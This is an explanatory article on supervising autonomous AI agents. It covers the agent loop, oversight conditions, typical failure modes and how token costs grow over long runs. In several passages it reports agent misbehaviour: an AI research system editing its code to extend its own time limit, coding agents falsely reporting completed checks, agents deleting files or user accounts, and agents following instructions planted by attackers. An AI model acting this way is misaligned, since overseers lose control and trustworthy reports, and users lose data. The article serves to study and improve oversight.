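# Supervising autonomous AI agents: keeping runs on course and limiting wasted computing

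## How an agent works through a task, and what supervising it requires

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or files. It combines a language model, the kind of program that answers questions in a chat window, with software that developers call a harness. The harness carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, are agents for programming, and most of the evidence on how to supervise agents comes from that field. A person describes a task in a sentence or two, and the agent may then work for minutes or hours without further input. Supervising it means noticing when the work has stopped serving what the person wanted and intervening, without spending so much effort that delegating the task is no longer worthwhile.

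The amount of work people can hand over in this way has grown fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks it with a "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert, not by how long the agent runs. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the horizon at which models succeed about half the time from some 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour figure is wide, from 5 to 66 hours. Agents do less well on everyday work than on the test tasks. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents finished 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks without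 human intervention, up from 13% in March. People now delegate half a day's work at a time, but somebody still has to step in more often than not.

### The loop

Every agent of this kind repeats a short cycle. Bolin (2026), who helps build Codex at OpenAI, describes its cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first combines the person's instruction, the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text. The model reads this text and produces either a request to use a tool (for instance, to list the files in a folder) or a message to the person. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message with no tool request.

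A step is one round of this cycle, in which the model reads, chooses an action and receives the result. A run is an agent's single attempt at a task, from the instruction until the agent stops. Research papers call the record of a run a trajectory. The word "turn" is confusing because Bolin uses it for the whole exchange between the person's message and the agent's closing message, while in Anthropic's documentation it means a single step.

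Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a small example of an agent told to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent first runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth step it writes a closing message and requests no tool, so the run ends. No person took part between the instruction and that message. The tests took the place of much of the supervision because they showed clearly whether the edit had worked, but many tasks outside programming have no such check.

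Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers measure and bill usage in tokens. Everything the model reads at a given step is its context: the instruction, the earlier steps, the tool results and any notes. In Codex, the harness resends all of this at every step because the model otherwise retains nothing from the previous step. This is also why long runs cost disproportionately more than short ones. The context window limits the total number of tokens the model can read and write at each step. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in response to one instruction and exhaust the window.

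Harnesses deal with this by compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary. Anthropic's documentation warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive the summary, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a separate file that the harness adds to every request. Someone who typed "don't touch the archive folder" at the start therefore can't assume that those words are still in the model's context two hundred steps later.

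A run usually ends when the model stops requesting tools. Its last message may be an answer or, as Bolin notes, a question to the person. An error, the person, or a limit on steps, tokens, money or time may also stop the run. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents sets no limit on steps or spending unless the developer does. The toolkit labels a run "success" when the model brings it to a normal close, before anyone has checked whether the work is what the person wanted.

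### The duplicate customers

Suppose the manager of a small wholesale firm gives an agent access to a folder and types, "remove duplicate customers and rerun the monthly report".

The agent first lists the folder and finds a table of customers, a table of orders and the script that produces the report. Next it opens the customer table and reads the first few rows, each with a customer number, a name, an email address and a postal address. Then it searches for identical rows and finds none, because every row has its own customer number. So it tries a looser test and counts the rows that share an email address with another row. It finds 240 out of 6,000, in 120 pairs.

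The agent now has to decide whether two rows with the same email address are one customer, which the manager never specified. "J. Novak" and "Jana Novak" at the same street address probably are. Two restaurants with the same email address but different delivery addresses may be separate customers who share a bookkeeper. A customer who changed her email address last year appears in two rows that don't match by email.

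That question raises others, such as which row of a pair should stay and whether "remove" means deleting the other row from the table or only leaving it out of the report. Past orders carry the customer number of the row to be deleted. If the report script skips any order whose customer it can't find, the month's reported sales will drop, and the script will still finish without an error.

The agent could stop and ask. It could also adopt the email rule, which is easy to compute, then delete 120 rows, run the script and close with "Removed 120 duplicate customers and reran the monthly report." That message would be true under the agent's rule, but the manager couldn't learn from it what the rule was. A run is off course when the agent's actions no longer serve what the person wanted, whether or not the agent reports success. If the manager didn't want the two restaurants merged, this run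 went off course when the agent adopted the rule.

### From goal to plan to execution

In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study of this problem, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary lab tasks. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks an agent to do and what it does. The model turns the goal into a plan, the tools turn the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong.

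In the customer example, reading "duplicate" as "same email address" is an error between goal and plan, even though every later command may work. If the agent planned to move each pair's orders to the surviving row before deleting the other, but ran the two commands in the wrong order, the error would be between plan and execution. A check that every command ran without an error message could miss both mistakes.

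According to Passi and Singh, the gap arises because people who give an agent a task also give it discretion over how to do it. A spreadsheet's "remove duplicates" command involves almost no discretion, since the user picks the columns that must match. The manager left that choice to the agent without realising there was one.

Current models are comparatively weak at tasks that require discretion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the results useful. The finding applies only loosely to sorting out a customer list, which is much easier than designing an evaluation, but neither task has an automatic test that can settle whether the answer is right.

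A correct result doesn't prove that the gap was closed, either. In one task at the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory averages the speeds for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the permitted tolerance, and the scientists at first took the run for a success. When they went through its steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Passi and Singh describe a single case at one laboratory, so we can't tell from it how common such luck is. But anyone who reused the agent's procedure on other flies would have no reason to expect a correct number.

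### What the supervisor needs

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. Knowledge is a realistic understanding of what the agent can do, how it works and where it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output. Control means being able to restrict its tools and data, require confirmation for certain actions, or forbid them. Intervention means pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down the work before errors compound.

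Products tend to offer the last of these most visibly, as a stop button. Suppose the manager has one and can watch the agent's commands scroll past. If she can't read them, the command that counts shared email addresses looks much like the command that deletes rows, and she has no more reason to press the button at step 5 than at step 50. Pressing it on a hunch would end good runs as readily as bad ones, and might leave the table half changed. If she can read the commands but doesn't know that agents fill gaps in instructions with their own rules, she won't be looking for such a rule and will take the email match for a technical detail. The button works in both cases, but she needs both observation and knowledge to know when to press it.

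Showing people more information doesn't ensure that they observe what an agent is doing. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The answer is only two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word log, which would take perhaps half an hour to read.

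The biology laboratory had a better check. For a task that involved classifying leg movements, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. Someone who knows how a fly walks can check the plot at a glance, but it doesn't reveal every error. An agent that confuses how two programming languages number video frames can shift every label by one frame and still produce a plausible plot. For the manager, the nearest equivalent would be a list of twenty pairs that the agent proposes to merge, where she'd probably spot the restaurants in under a minute.

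A limit also gives little control if it sits in a file the agent can edit. Passi and Singh recall an early test of The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that automates research. Its developers had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments overran, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Passi and Singh write that builders of the agent products they have observed usually emphasise intervention, and sometimes control, at the expense of knowledge and observation. They give no count, so this is an informed impression. They explain, plausibly, that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. They also concede that a person who reviews every action gets little out of having an agent.

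### Before, during and after the run

Nobody can attend to everything, so a person has to choose when to check an agent. A supervision regime is a settled arrangement of who or what checks an agent, when, and with what power to stop it. Any such regime divides its effort among the periods before, during and after the run.

Before the run, the person can set boundaries and explain the task, which Passi and Singh call steering. The manager might give the agent a copy of the customer table instead of the original, and tell it that rows count as duplicates only if the email and postal addresses both match. This takes little effort, but she has to foresee the question. Some tools separate planning from doing. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the files and proposes a plan without editing them, so the email rule could come up before the agent deleted any rows.

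During the run, the person can watch, interrupt and answer approval prompts, in which the agent pauses to ask permission before an action. Refusing permission doesn't necessarily end the run. In Anthropic's toolkit, the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool request, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. If the manager blocks a deletion without giving a reason, the agent may try to apply the same email rule with a different command. Supervision at this stage is limited mainly by the person's attention. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people who rarely see mistakes stop looking for them.

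After the run, the person can examine the output and the trajectory, then correct the work or start again. The manager can now review everything the agent did at her own pace, but she can change fewer of the consequences. She can easily restore 120 deleted rows if someone kept a copy of the table, but if the report has already gone to the firm's bank, she has to write to the bank to correct it.

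## How runs go off course, and the signs

To intervene in time, the manager with the duplicate customers would have to notice a wrong turn while the agent was still working. The largest record of such turns comes from programming. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed logs that developers had published from 20,574 sessions with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded almost half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

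The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, misreported its own work in 23%, wrote faulty code in 18%, misdiagnosed the project in 12%, went beyond the request in 10% and issued malformed commands in 3%. An episode can fall into more than one category. The figures leave out errors that developers fixed silently or never noticed. The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of them.

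An agent may break an instruction because it misread the instruction, lost track of it or applied it badly. It may also recognise a restriction and look for a way round it, as the AI Scientist seems to have done when it tried to extend its own time limit. Preventing circumvention requires barriers that the agent can't remove. To catch a misreading, somebody has to notice that the agent is doing the wrong thing, even if its work looks orderly. Logs don't always show which of the two happened. Tang and colleagues attribute 36% of their episodes to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction, but that label doesn't show why the agent failed to follow it.

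### Misread instructions and wrong assumptions

As with the duplicate customers, a model may settle on one plausible reading of a short request and work sensibly towards the wrong result. Tang and colleagues reproduce a case in which a developer working on a page of popular memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent agreed and built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls. The developer, who apparently expected buttons for moving between pages, then asked how to get to the next one. The agent's reply to the original request had opened with a short plan that included making the page "scrollable", so anyone who compared the plan with the request could have caught the mistake there.

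In 44% of the episodes of misread intent, the developer had left out something that mattered. Better wording would prevent some of these.

An agent can also understand the request but get the facts wrong. Another developer pasted in the output of a failed build, with errors that named particular files. The agent answered that those files didn't exist in the project and blamed outdated settings at the hosting service. When the developer ran the build again, it failed on the same files. Tang and colleagues attribute 41% of such wrong diagnoses to acting before gathering enough information. In a log, this tends to show up as a claim about a file, table or account that the agent hasn't opened.

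Skipping that step can do a lot of damage. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied computer-use agents, which operate an ordinary desktop with mouse and keyboard commands. They put two scripts in a folder and asked agents to run a script to tidy it. Agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. Across 30 tasks with missing or ambiguous details, nine models began an undesirable course of action in 74% of cases on average, and completed it in 43%. The researchers designed these tasks to provoke bad guesses, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday work. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the figures are also out of date.

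Newer models still guess. In the XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of 108 office and professional tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agents were generally competent at clicking, typing and coding. But when applying for a DS-2019, a US form for exchange visitors, the weaker runs submitted the form without the required financial evidence, although the agent could have asked a simulated user for it. A supervisor might notice the agent reaching a field it has no information for and continuing without asking.

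### Slips between plan and action

In a purchase-order task from *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 had to append approved purchases to a workbook. It edited the file's underlying code instead of using the spreadsheet program, and overwrote a protected row. The sign of this kind of error is a change to an existing row in the workbook when the plan called for a new one.

Timing causes other mistakes. A computer-use agent looks at a screenshot, thinks, and then clicks. On a booking site with a moving pop-up window, agents clicked where the close button had been in the screenshot, but it had since moved. The supervisor would see a click that changes nothing.

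Malformed commands are easier to spot, because the command line usually rejects them at once. One agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of the Windows command line didn't accept. Tang and colleagues found that agents fix these errors without help more often than other mistakes, and a person usually doesn't need to step in.

A mistake that goes unnoticed can lead to a false report. One developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a piece of work was complete and functioning. The agent reported that all ten items were done and claimed to have run checks. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got a database error, because a column the feature needed didn't exist. Before relying on such a report, a supervisor has to find the check in the log and confirm that it tested the feature the user cares about.

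### Lost constraints and drifting goals

Compaction can remove details that the agent gathers during a run, as well as its early instructions. In a reimbursement task in *OSWorld 2.0*, agents had to read the rules for account codes, match receipts to bank charges and fill in a web form. Claude Opus 4.7 retained much of the evidence, but it no longer had the exact daily allowances and attachment details right when it submitted the claim. The researchers attribute such errors to agents keeping the task's state only in their compressed reasoning.

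Agents can also easily miss constraints that arrive during a run. In the purchase-order task, new chat messages changed the budget and the permitted vendors while the agent was working. Agents tended to disregard the messages and stick with their earlier decisions. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but missed a colleague's approval. A supervisor who knows about a change can check whether it appears in the agent's next plan or notes. Small errors of form, such as a wrong file name or format, also suggest that the agent may have missed other parts of the instruction.

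Forgetting doesn't explain most broken constraints, however. Tang and colleagues attribute only 4% of their episodes to lost context. In one of the worst cases, an agent changed the configuration of a login service and destroyed the existing user accounts. The developer told it so in capitals, but despite this clear and recent warning, the agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the accounts again. The 4% figure calls for caution because the language model that assigned causes agreed with the experts only 72% of the time, and because most sessions were short, with a median of three to five developer messages for the main agents. Still, a supervisor shouldn't assume that repeating a broken constraint will be enough.

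Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from the goal in its original instruction "goal drift". *Technical Report* (2025) measured it by giving agents competing goals in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents drifted, and they drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and when the environment put pressure on them. The experiments suggest that pattern-matching is part of the cause, with the model becoming more likely to continue the pattern of its recent steps deep into a long context.

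Newer models no longer show that result in the same form. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a stock-trading simulation in which agents had to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal well, even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. Pattern-matching would explain this too. It is therefore risky to hand a half-finished run to a better model in the hope that it will notice what went wrong. If its first actions continue the earlier pattern, it probably hasn't noticed the problem.

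### Repetition, extra work and impossible goals

When an action fails, the context at the next step is almost the same, with one error message added, so the model may well choose the same action again. One agent in *OSWorld 2.0* met an unexpected prompt and repeatedly force-quit the office program, ignoring its warnings about document recovery. An observer can tell that something is wrong without understanding the task when the same command keeps returning the same result, or when the agent opens the same file for the fifth time.

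Plain repetition has become a minor part of what newer models do. *OSWorld 2.0* sorted the agents' activity into categories and found that repetition and visible goal drift each rarely took up more than 2% of any model's effort. It describes a different problem in Opus 4.7, which kept working without converging. Asked to build an animated transition in a presentation program, the model went on searching and editing by hand and ended with a set of pictures that only approximated the effect. Each step differed from the one before, so a rule that looks for identical commands would have missed the problem. Somebody would have had to check whether the slide was any closer to the required transition than it had been twenty steps earlier.

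Switching back and forth between methods is a related sign. MiniMax M3, a weaker model in the same test, switched the most between writing code and using the visible interface, and scored zero on 45% of the tasks. The switching may not have caused those scores, since a weak model may switch methods because it is failing, and the test included only one run per model and task.

Some runs go off course because the agent does more than it was asked to do. The agents that Tang and colleagues studied took a question as permission to make changes, or a narrow task as permission to do a wider one. In one case, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was showing in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the proportions of the slides, although the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Edits that follow a question are an obvious warning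 sign. Another is a longer list of changed files than the request would explain, as when a developer asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column and got a full migration procedure.

A supervisor needs a way to tell which detours are faults. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions for an action to be on task. It must serve the user's instruction rather than someone else's, it must have no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and it must be possible to interpret it as contributing, directly or indirectly, to the task. An action can be inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful and still meet all three. In the customer example, opening the orders table to see how it refers to customers is on task even if nothing comes of it, but tidying up the column names is not.

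People can apply this test quite consistently. Three annotators labelled 2,264 actions from 558 runs, and their agreement reached 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They labelled 1,000 actions off task: 562 followed instructions that attackers had planted on the screen, 210 did unintended harm and 228 were merely irrelevant. These shares don't reflect how often such actions occur in ordinary use, because the researchers selected runs in which attacks had succeeded and inserted many of the other deviations themselves. A deliberately inserted file deletion may also be easier to recognise than a natural mistake. The annotators also judged one action at a time and didn't have to keep up with a running agent.

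An agent may also pursue a goal that makes no sense. Shayegani and colleagues asked agents to create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (disk space used as extra memory) on a disk that was far too small. After failing with the graphical tools, agents turned to powerful terminal commands, which sometimes left the virtual computer unable to start. Other agents scrolled endlessly through YouTube for a video supposedly uploaded 46 years ago. In such cases no method can work, but the agent keeps trying new ones, often more drastic than the last. Even someone who doesn't know the commands can notice this escalation if the agent describes what it is doing.

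Shayegani and colleagues found what they call blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of cases across the nine models and all 90 tasks, some of which involved harmful content hidden in files. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, 63.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 95.5%. The average was 87.4% for contradictory or impossible goals. These tests used older models and tasks built to expose the weakness, but later models still show it sometimes. In *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent noticed that only about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. The two studies use different tasks, so comparing them can't show how far the tendency has weakened.

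### Several agents at work

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own context. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that each agent then makes decisions with incomplete information. If one agent merged the manager's customers and another wrote the report, the second might receive a clean table and never learn that an email rule had produced it.

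In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the failures of seven multi-agent systems. They developed their categories on 150 run records with the help of expert annotators, whose agreement was 0.88 according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). A language model then applied the categories to a larger collection, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 records. The taxonomy has 14 types of failure in three groups: poor design of the system and its agents' roles, misalignment between agents (such as one withholding information from another), and inadequate checking of the result. Several types, such as repeating a step or acting against one's own stated reasoning, also occur in single agents.

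Later taxonomies concentrate on the handover from one agent to the next. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes one that distinguishes missing data, drifting references, corrupted content and work sent to an agent that can't do it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a good example of missing data. Agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later ones settled on a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence. In another case, the agents criticised each other's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

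These failures are hard to see from outside. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal, and that language models acting as judges may disagree about what went wrong. The signs are easier to find in the messages between agents, where a conclusion that becomes more certain from one message to the next without new evidence is worth questioning.

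The false-alarm rate of these signs is unknown. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes its taxonomy as a basis for detecting failures early, but its categories come only from incorrect runs. Tang and colleagues likewise collected only episodes that a developer objected to. Successful runs also contain wrong guesses and repeated commands, but neither study can be used to estimate how many. These signs therefore justify a closer look at a run but are seldom sufficient reason to stop it.

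### When failures appear

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on timing. Each of its 26 programming tasks has 5 to 15 rounds, and every round brings a new request that builds on or revises the agent's earlier work. Automatic tests check the new requirement and all the old ones that still apply, and the first failure ends the attempt. The researchers tested 13 agents four times on each task and grouped them by overall score.

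Among the weakest agents, 57.4% of failed attempts broke down in the first fifth of the rounds, compared with 29.4% for the middle group and 14.4% for the strongest group (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6). A strong agent may fail at almost any point. The last fifth of the rounds contained 19.1% of the strongest group's failures, close to the 20% expected if failures were spread evenly.

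Carefully checking the first result therefore reveals a lot about a weak or unfamiliar agent. With a strong agent, the same check would catch about one in seven failures, and a series of good results is a poor reason to stop checking. Each round in this test is a complete request rather than a step, so the figures show how far into a collaboration trouble appears. They don't show whether the manager should look at her customer list after five minutes or after fifty.

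A change to earlier requirements is a better warning sign than how long a run has lasted. In the first three rounds, agents passed 43% of the rounds that only added something, 32% of those that corrected an earlier requirement and 25% of those that contradicted one. In later rounds the difference largely disappeared. The strongest agents also sometimes broke a working feature while adding another, so it makes sense to check the old results as well as the new one after each request.

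Unusually long output is a weaker sign of failure. In rounds 1 to 9, failing attempts produced 1.1 to 3.1 times as many tokens as successful ones in the same round. The ratio was only 1.1 in the first round, where the weak agents fail most, and the highest ratio is based on 54 failures. Shen and colleagues note that a harder situation may cause both the failure and the longer output.

Outside programming, agents fail more often on longer tasks. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the models compared by task length completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, so an agent can do much of a long job properly and still miss something that decides the outcome. Trouble also tends to recur. Tang and colleagues found misalignment in 52% of sessions that followed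 a troubled session on the same project, and in 34% of those that followed a clean one.

None of these studies timed each type of failure within a single run, so the last column of the table is based on the mechanisms and cases described above. It is a guide to where to look first.

| Failure | Visible sign | Usual moment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the instruction differently from what the person meant | The plan contains a rule or feature that the person didn't ask for | In the first reply or plan, before any change |
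| It fills a gap with a wrong assumption | It makes claims about a file it hasn't opened, or carries on without information it needs | Before the first important action, and wherever information is missing |
| Execution departs from the plan | An error message, a click without effect, or a change to the wrong row or file | Whenever the agent changes something |
| It loses an early constraint | Wrong names or formats; the rule no longer appears in plans or notes | After many steps, after a summary, or after a change in the requirements |
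| It repeats itself | The same command brings the same result, or varied work brings the goal no closer | After an obstacle |
| It enlarges the task | Edits in answer to a question; more changed files than the request explains | From the first edit onwards |
| It pursues an impossible or senseless goal | More drastic methods after each failure | After the first failed attempt, though the request itself often reveals the problem |
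| Several agents pass on incomplete information | A conclusion becomes more certain without new evidence | At each handover |

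## What a run off course costs

When an agent goes off course and nobody notices, the person running it pays for every step it takes afterwards. Later steps usually cost more, because the model rereads its whole context at each step and the context keeps growing. If an agent makes a mistake at step 20 and nobody notices until step 80, the 60 steps in between therefore cost much more than 60 early steps would.

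### How the bill grows with the length of a run

Suppose the context starts at c tokens and grows by d tokens with each step. The model then reads c tokens at the first step, c + d at the second, c + 2d at the third, and c + (n − 1)d at step n. Adding these up gives the total for a run of n steps:

n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2

The first part grows in proportion to the number of steps. The second grows roughly with the square of that number, so it makes up most of the total in a long run.

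Suppose an agent rereads its whole context at each step, and the context starts at c = 10,000 tokens and grows by d = 2,000 per step. The agent reads 580,000 tokens in a 20-step run and 7.12 million in an 80-step run, about twelve times as many. The last 20 of those 80 steps account for almost 3 million tokens, about five times as many as the first 20. If the 80-step run went off course after step 20, 92% of its tokens were read after the mistake.

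Smith (2026) explains in *DigDig* that most of an agent's expense comes from the model's input rather than its output.

Context grows less evenly in real runs than in the formula. Opening a long file or running a set of tests can add far more than 2,000 tokens in a single step, while a simple edit adds little. In harnesses that summarise, compaction shrinks the context partway through the run, so the formula overstates the total. The starting size also varies a lot. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, found that Claude Code's context held about 22,000 tokens before the task began, partly because the harness describes 27 built-in tools to the model. With c = 22,000 instead of 10,000, the model would read 820,000 tokens over the 20-step run.

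Providers limit the growth in cost by caching. Once a provider has processed a stretch of context, it can keep the result for the next step and charge less for those tokens, though caching doesn't reduce the number of tokens in the context. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a study of program repair, used the November 2025 list prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A million input tokens cost $3 without caching. With caching, they cost $3.75 when they entered the cache and $0.30 each time the model read them again. At those prices, the reading in the example costs the following amounts, excluding the text that the model writes.

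| Steps | Tokens read | Price without caching | Price with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 580,000 | $1.74 | $0.34 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | $5.88 | $0.89 |
| 60 | 4,140,000 | $12.42 | $1.68 |
| 80 | 7,120,000 | $21.36 | $2.72 |

Caching cuts the price of the longest run by 87%, but that run still costs eight times as much as the shortest. The discount can also be lost while the agent is idle, because a cache expires, sometimes after a few minutes. If an agent waits an hour for someone to answer a question, the provider may charge the full rate for its whole context when it resumes.

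In a long run, nearly everything the model reads is text it has already processed. Alier Forment and colleagues published their token usage from preparing a study with Claude Code. Over eight days, the model read 1.66 billion tokens, 97.1% of them from the cache, and wrote 3.8 million.

For the same reason, a usage report that shows only uncached input can be misleading. In the repair study, Claude Code's failed runs cost about twice as much as its successful runs and reread more than twice as many tokens from the cache, but they used fewer uncached input tokens, 245 on average compared with 799.

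### What extra spending buys

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured these costs over about 16,000 runs. Eight models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each attempted 500 programming problems four times in the same harness. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software with tests to check the solutions. No person intervened, and the harness carried the full history forward at every step without summarising it, as in the formula above.

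On average, a run used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single reasoning question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about a coding problem. The problem that used the most tokens took around 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. If each step adds a similar amount, input grows quadratically, which is enough to produce such totals, although Bai and colleagues describe the growth as exponential.

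The paper gives two very different figures for how much the cost of one task can vary. According to the abstract, runs on the same task can differ by up to 30 times in total tokens, but a chart in the body puts the most expensive run at about twice the cost of the cheapest. The chart shows an average. For each model and problem, the researchers divided the cost of the most expensive of the four runs by that of the cheapest, then averaged the ratios over the 500 problems. The thirtyfold difference is an extreme that appears only in the abstract and introduction, with no count of how many runs came near it.

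Someone who has run a task once can therefore expect a repeat to cost perhaps half or twice as much, but the difference could be larger. The spread was also wider on the expensive problems, where a wrong estimate matters most. Alier Forment and colleagues found a similar spread when they repeated 21 configurations of agent and model without changing anything between attempts. A configuration's largest token count was typically 1.5 times its smallest, and 5.4 times in the widest case.

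Bai and colleagues then checked whether more expensive runs were more accurate by ranking each model's four runs on a problem by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy declined at the higher token levels. Because this method compares runs on the same problem, the results can't simply reflect hard problems costing more and failing more often.

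The extra money seems to have gone to repeated work on the same files. The logs show that agents reopened and re-edited files much more often in the expensive runs than in the cheap ones. An agent may need to look at a file again to check an edit. But on problems that every model solved, around half of all file actions by higher-cost models, such as Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, repeated an earlier action on the same file.

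Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. Kimi-K2 had the highest cost and the lowest accuracy of the eight models.

All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and all eight failed another 100. An agent that could recognise a hopeless task would stop early on those 100, but the models generally used more tokens on them than on the 230. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens, and Kimi-K2 used about 2 million. Bai and colleagues suggest that models have no reliable way of recognising a task they can't solve. A problem that eight models failed isn't necessarily unsolvable, though, and a longer attempt at a hard problem can be reasonable. The difference between the models is harder to justify, since Kimi-K2 used at least four times as many extra tokens as GPT-5 without solving any more of these problems.

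### Forecasting the cost

A person who knew how many tokens a task should take could tell when a run was using too many, but human judgements of difficulty give only a rough idea. Software developers had estimated how long each of the 500 problems would take a person, and Bai and colleagues compared those estimates with the tokens the agents used. The two rankings agreed only modestly, with a correlation of 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, and 11% of the problems rated at over an hour used fewer than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

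The agents did little better when the researchers asked each of them to inspect the project and estimate its own token use before attempting a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of its output tokens had the highest correlation with actual use, 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation from task to task. Input tokens, which make up most of the bill, were harder to predict for every model except Kimi-K2, which reached 0.38.

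Every model also tended to underestimate, especially for input. The instructions included a worked example totaling 1.27 million tokens, which might have anchored the estimates, so the researchers repeated the test on two models without the example. The underestimates grew larger, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Forecasting a run's cost also costs money. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as the task, but those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task. A cheap forecast may still help to pick out the tasks most likely to be expensive, and Bai and colleagues claim no more than that. The manager with the duplicate customers couldn't use it to work out whether her run should cost fifty cents or five dollars.

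### Failed runs against successful ones

Several studies have compared what agents spend on failed and successful attempts. Nashid and colleagues tested four agents on 404 software bugs that each required changes in several separate places in the code. A bug counted as fixed if the program then passed all its tests. All four agents spent more money and time on the bugs they failed to fix.

| Agent | Bugs fixed | Average cost, successful run | Average cost, failed run | Ratio | Average time, successful and failed |
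|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 27% | $0.49 | $0.62 | 1.3 | 5.6 and 7.5 minutes |
| Gemini CLI | 43% | $0.37 | $2.02 | 5.4 | 2.5 and 7.9 minutes |
| Codex | 87% | $0.17 | $0.30 | 1.7 | 5.2 and 22.2 minutes |
| Claude Code | 93% | $1.88 | $3.69 | 2.0 | 5.8 and 10.7 minutes |

The dollar figures for Codex are less certain than the others. Codex didn't log its token use, so the researchers reconstructed it from the recorded text and may have missed much of what the harness resent at each step. The run times don't depend on that reconstruction, and Codex's failed runs lasted more than four times as long as its successful ones.

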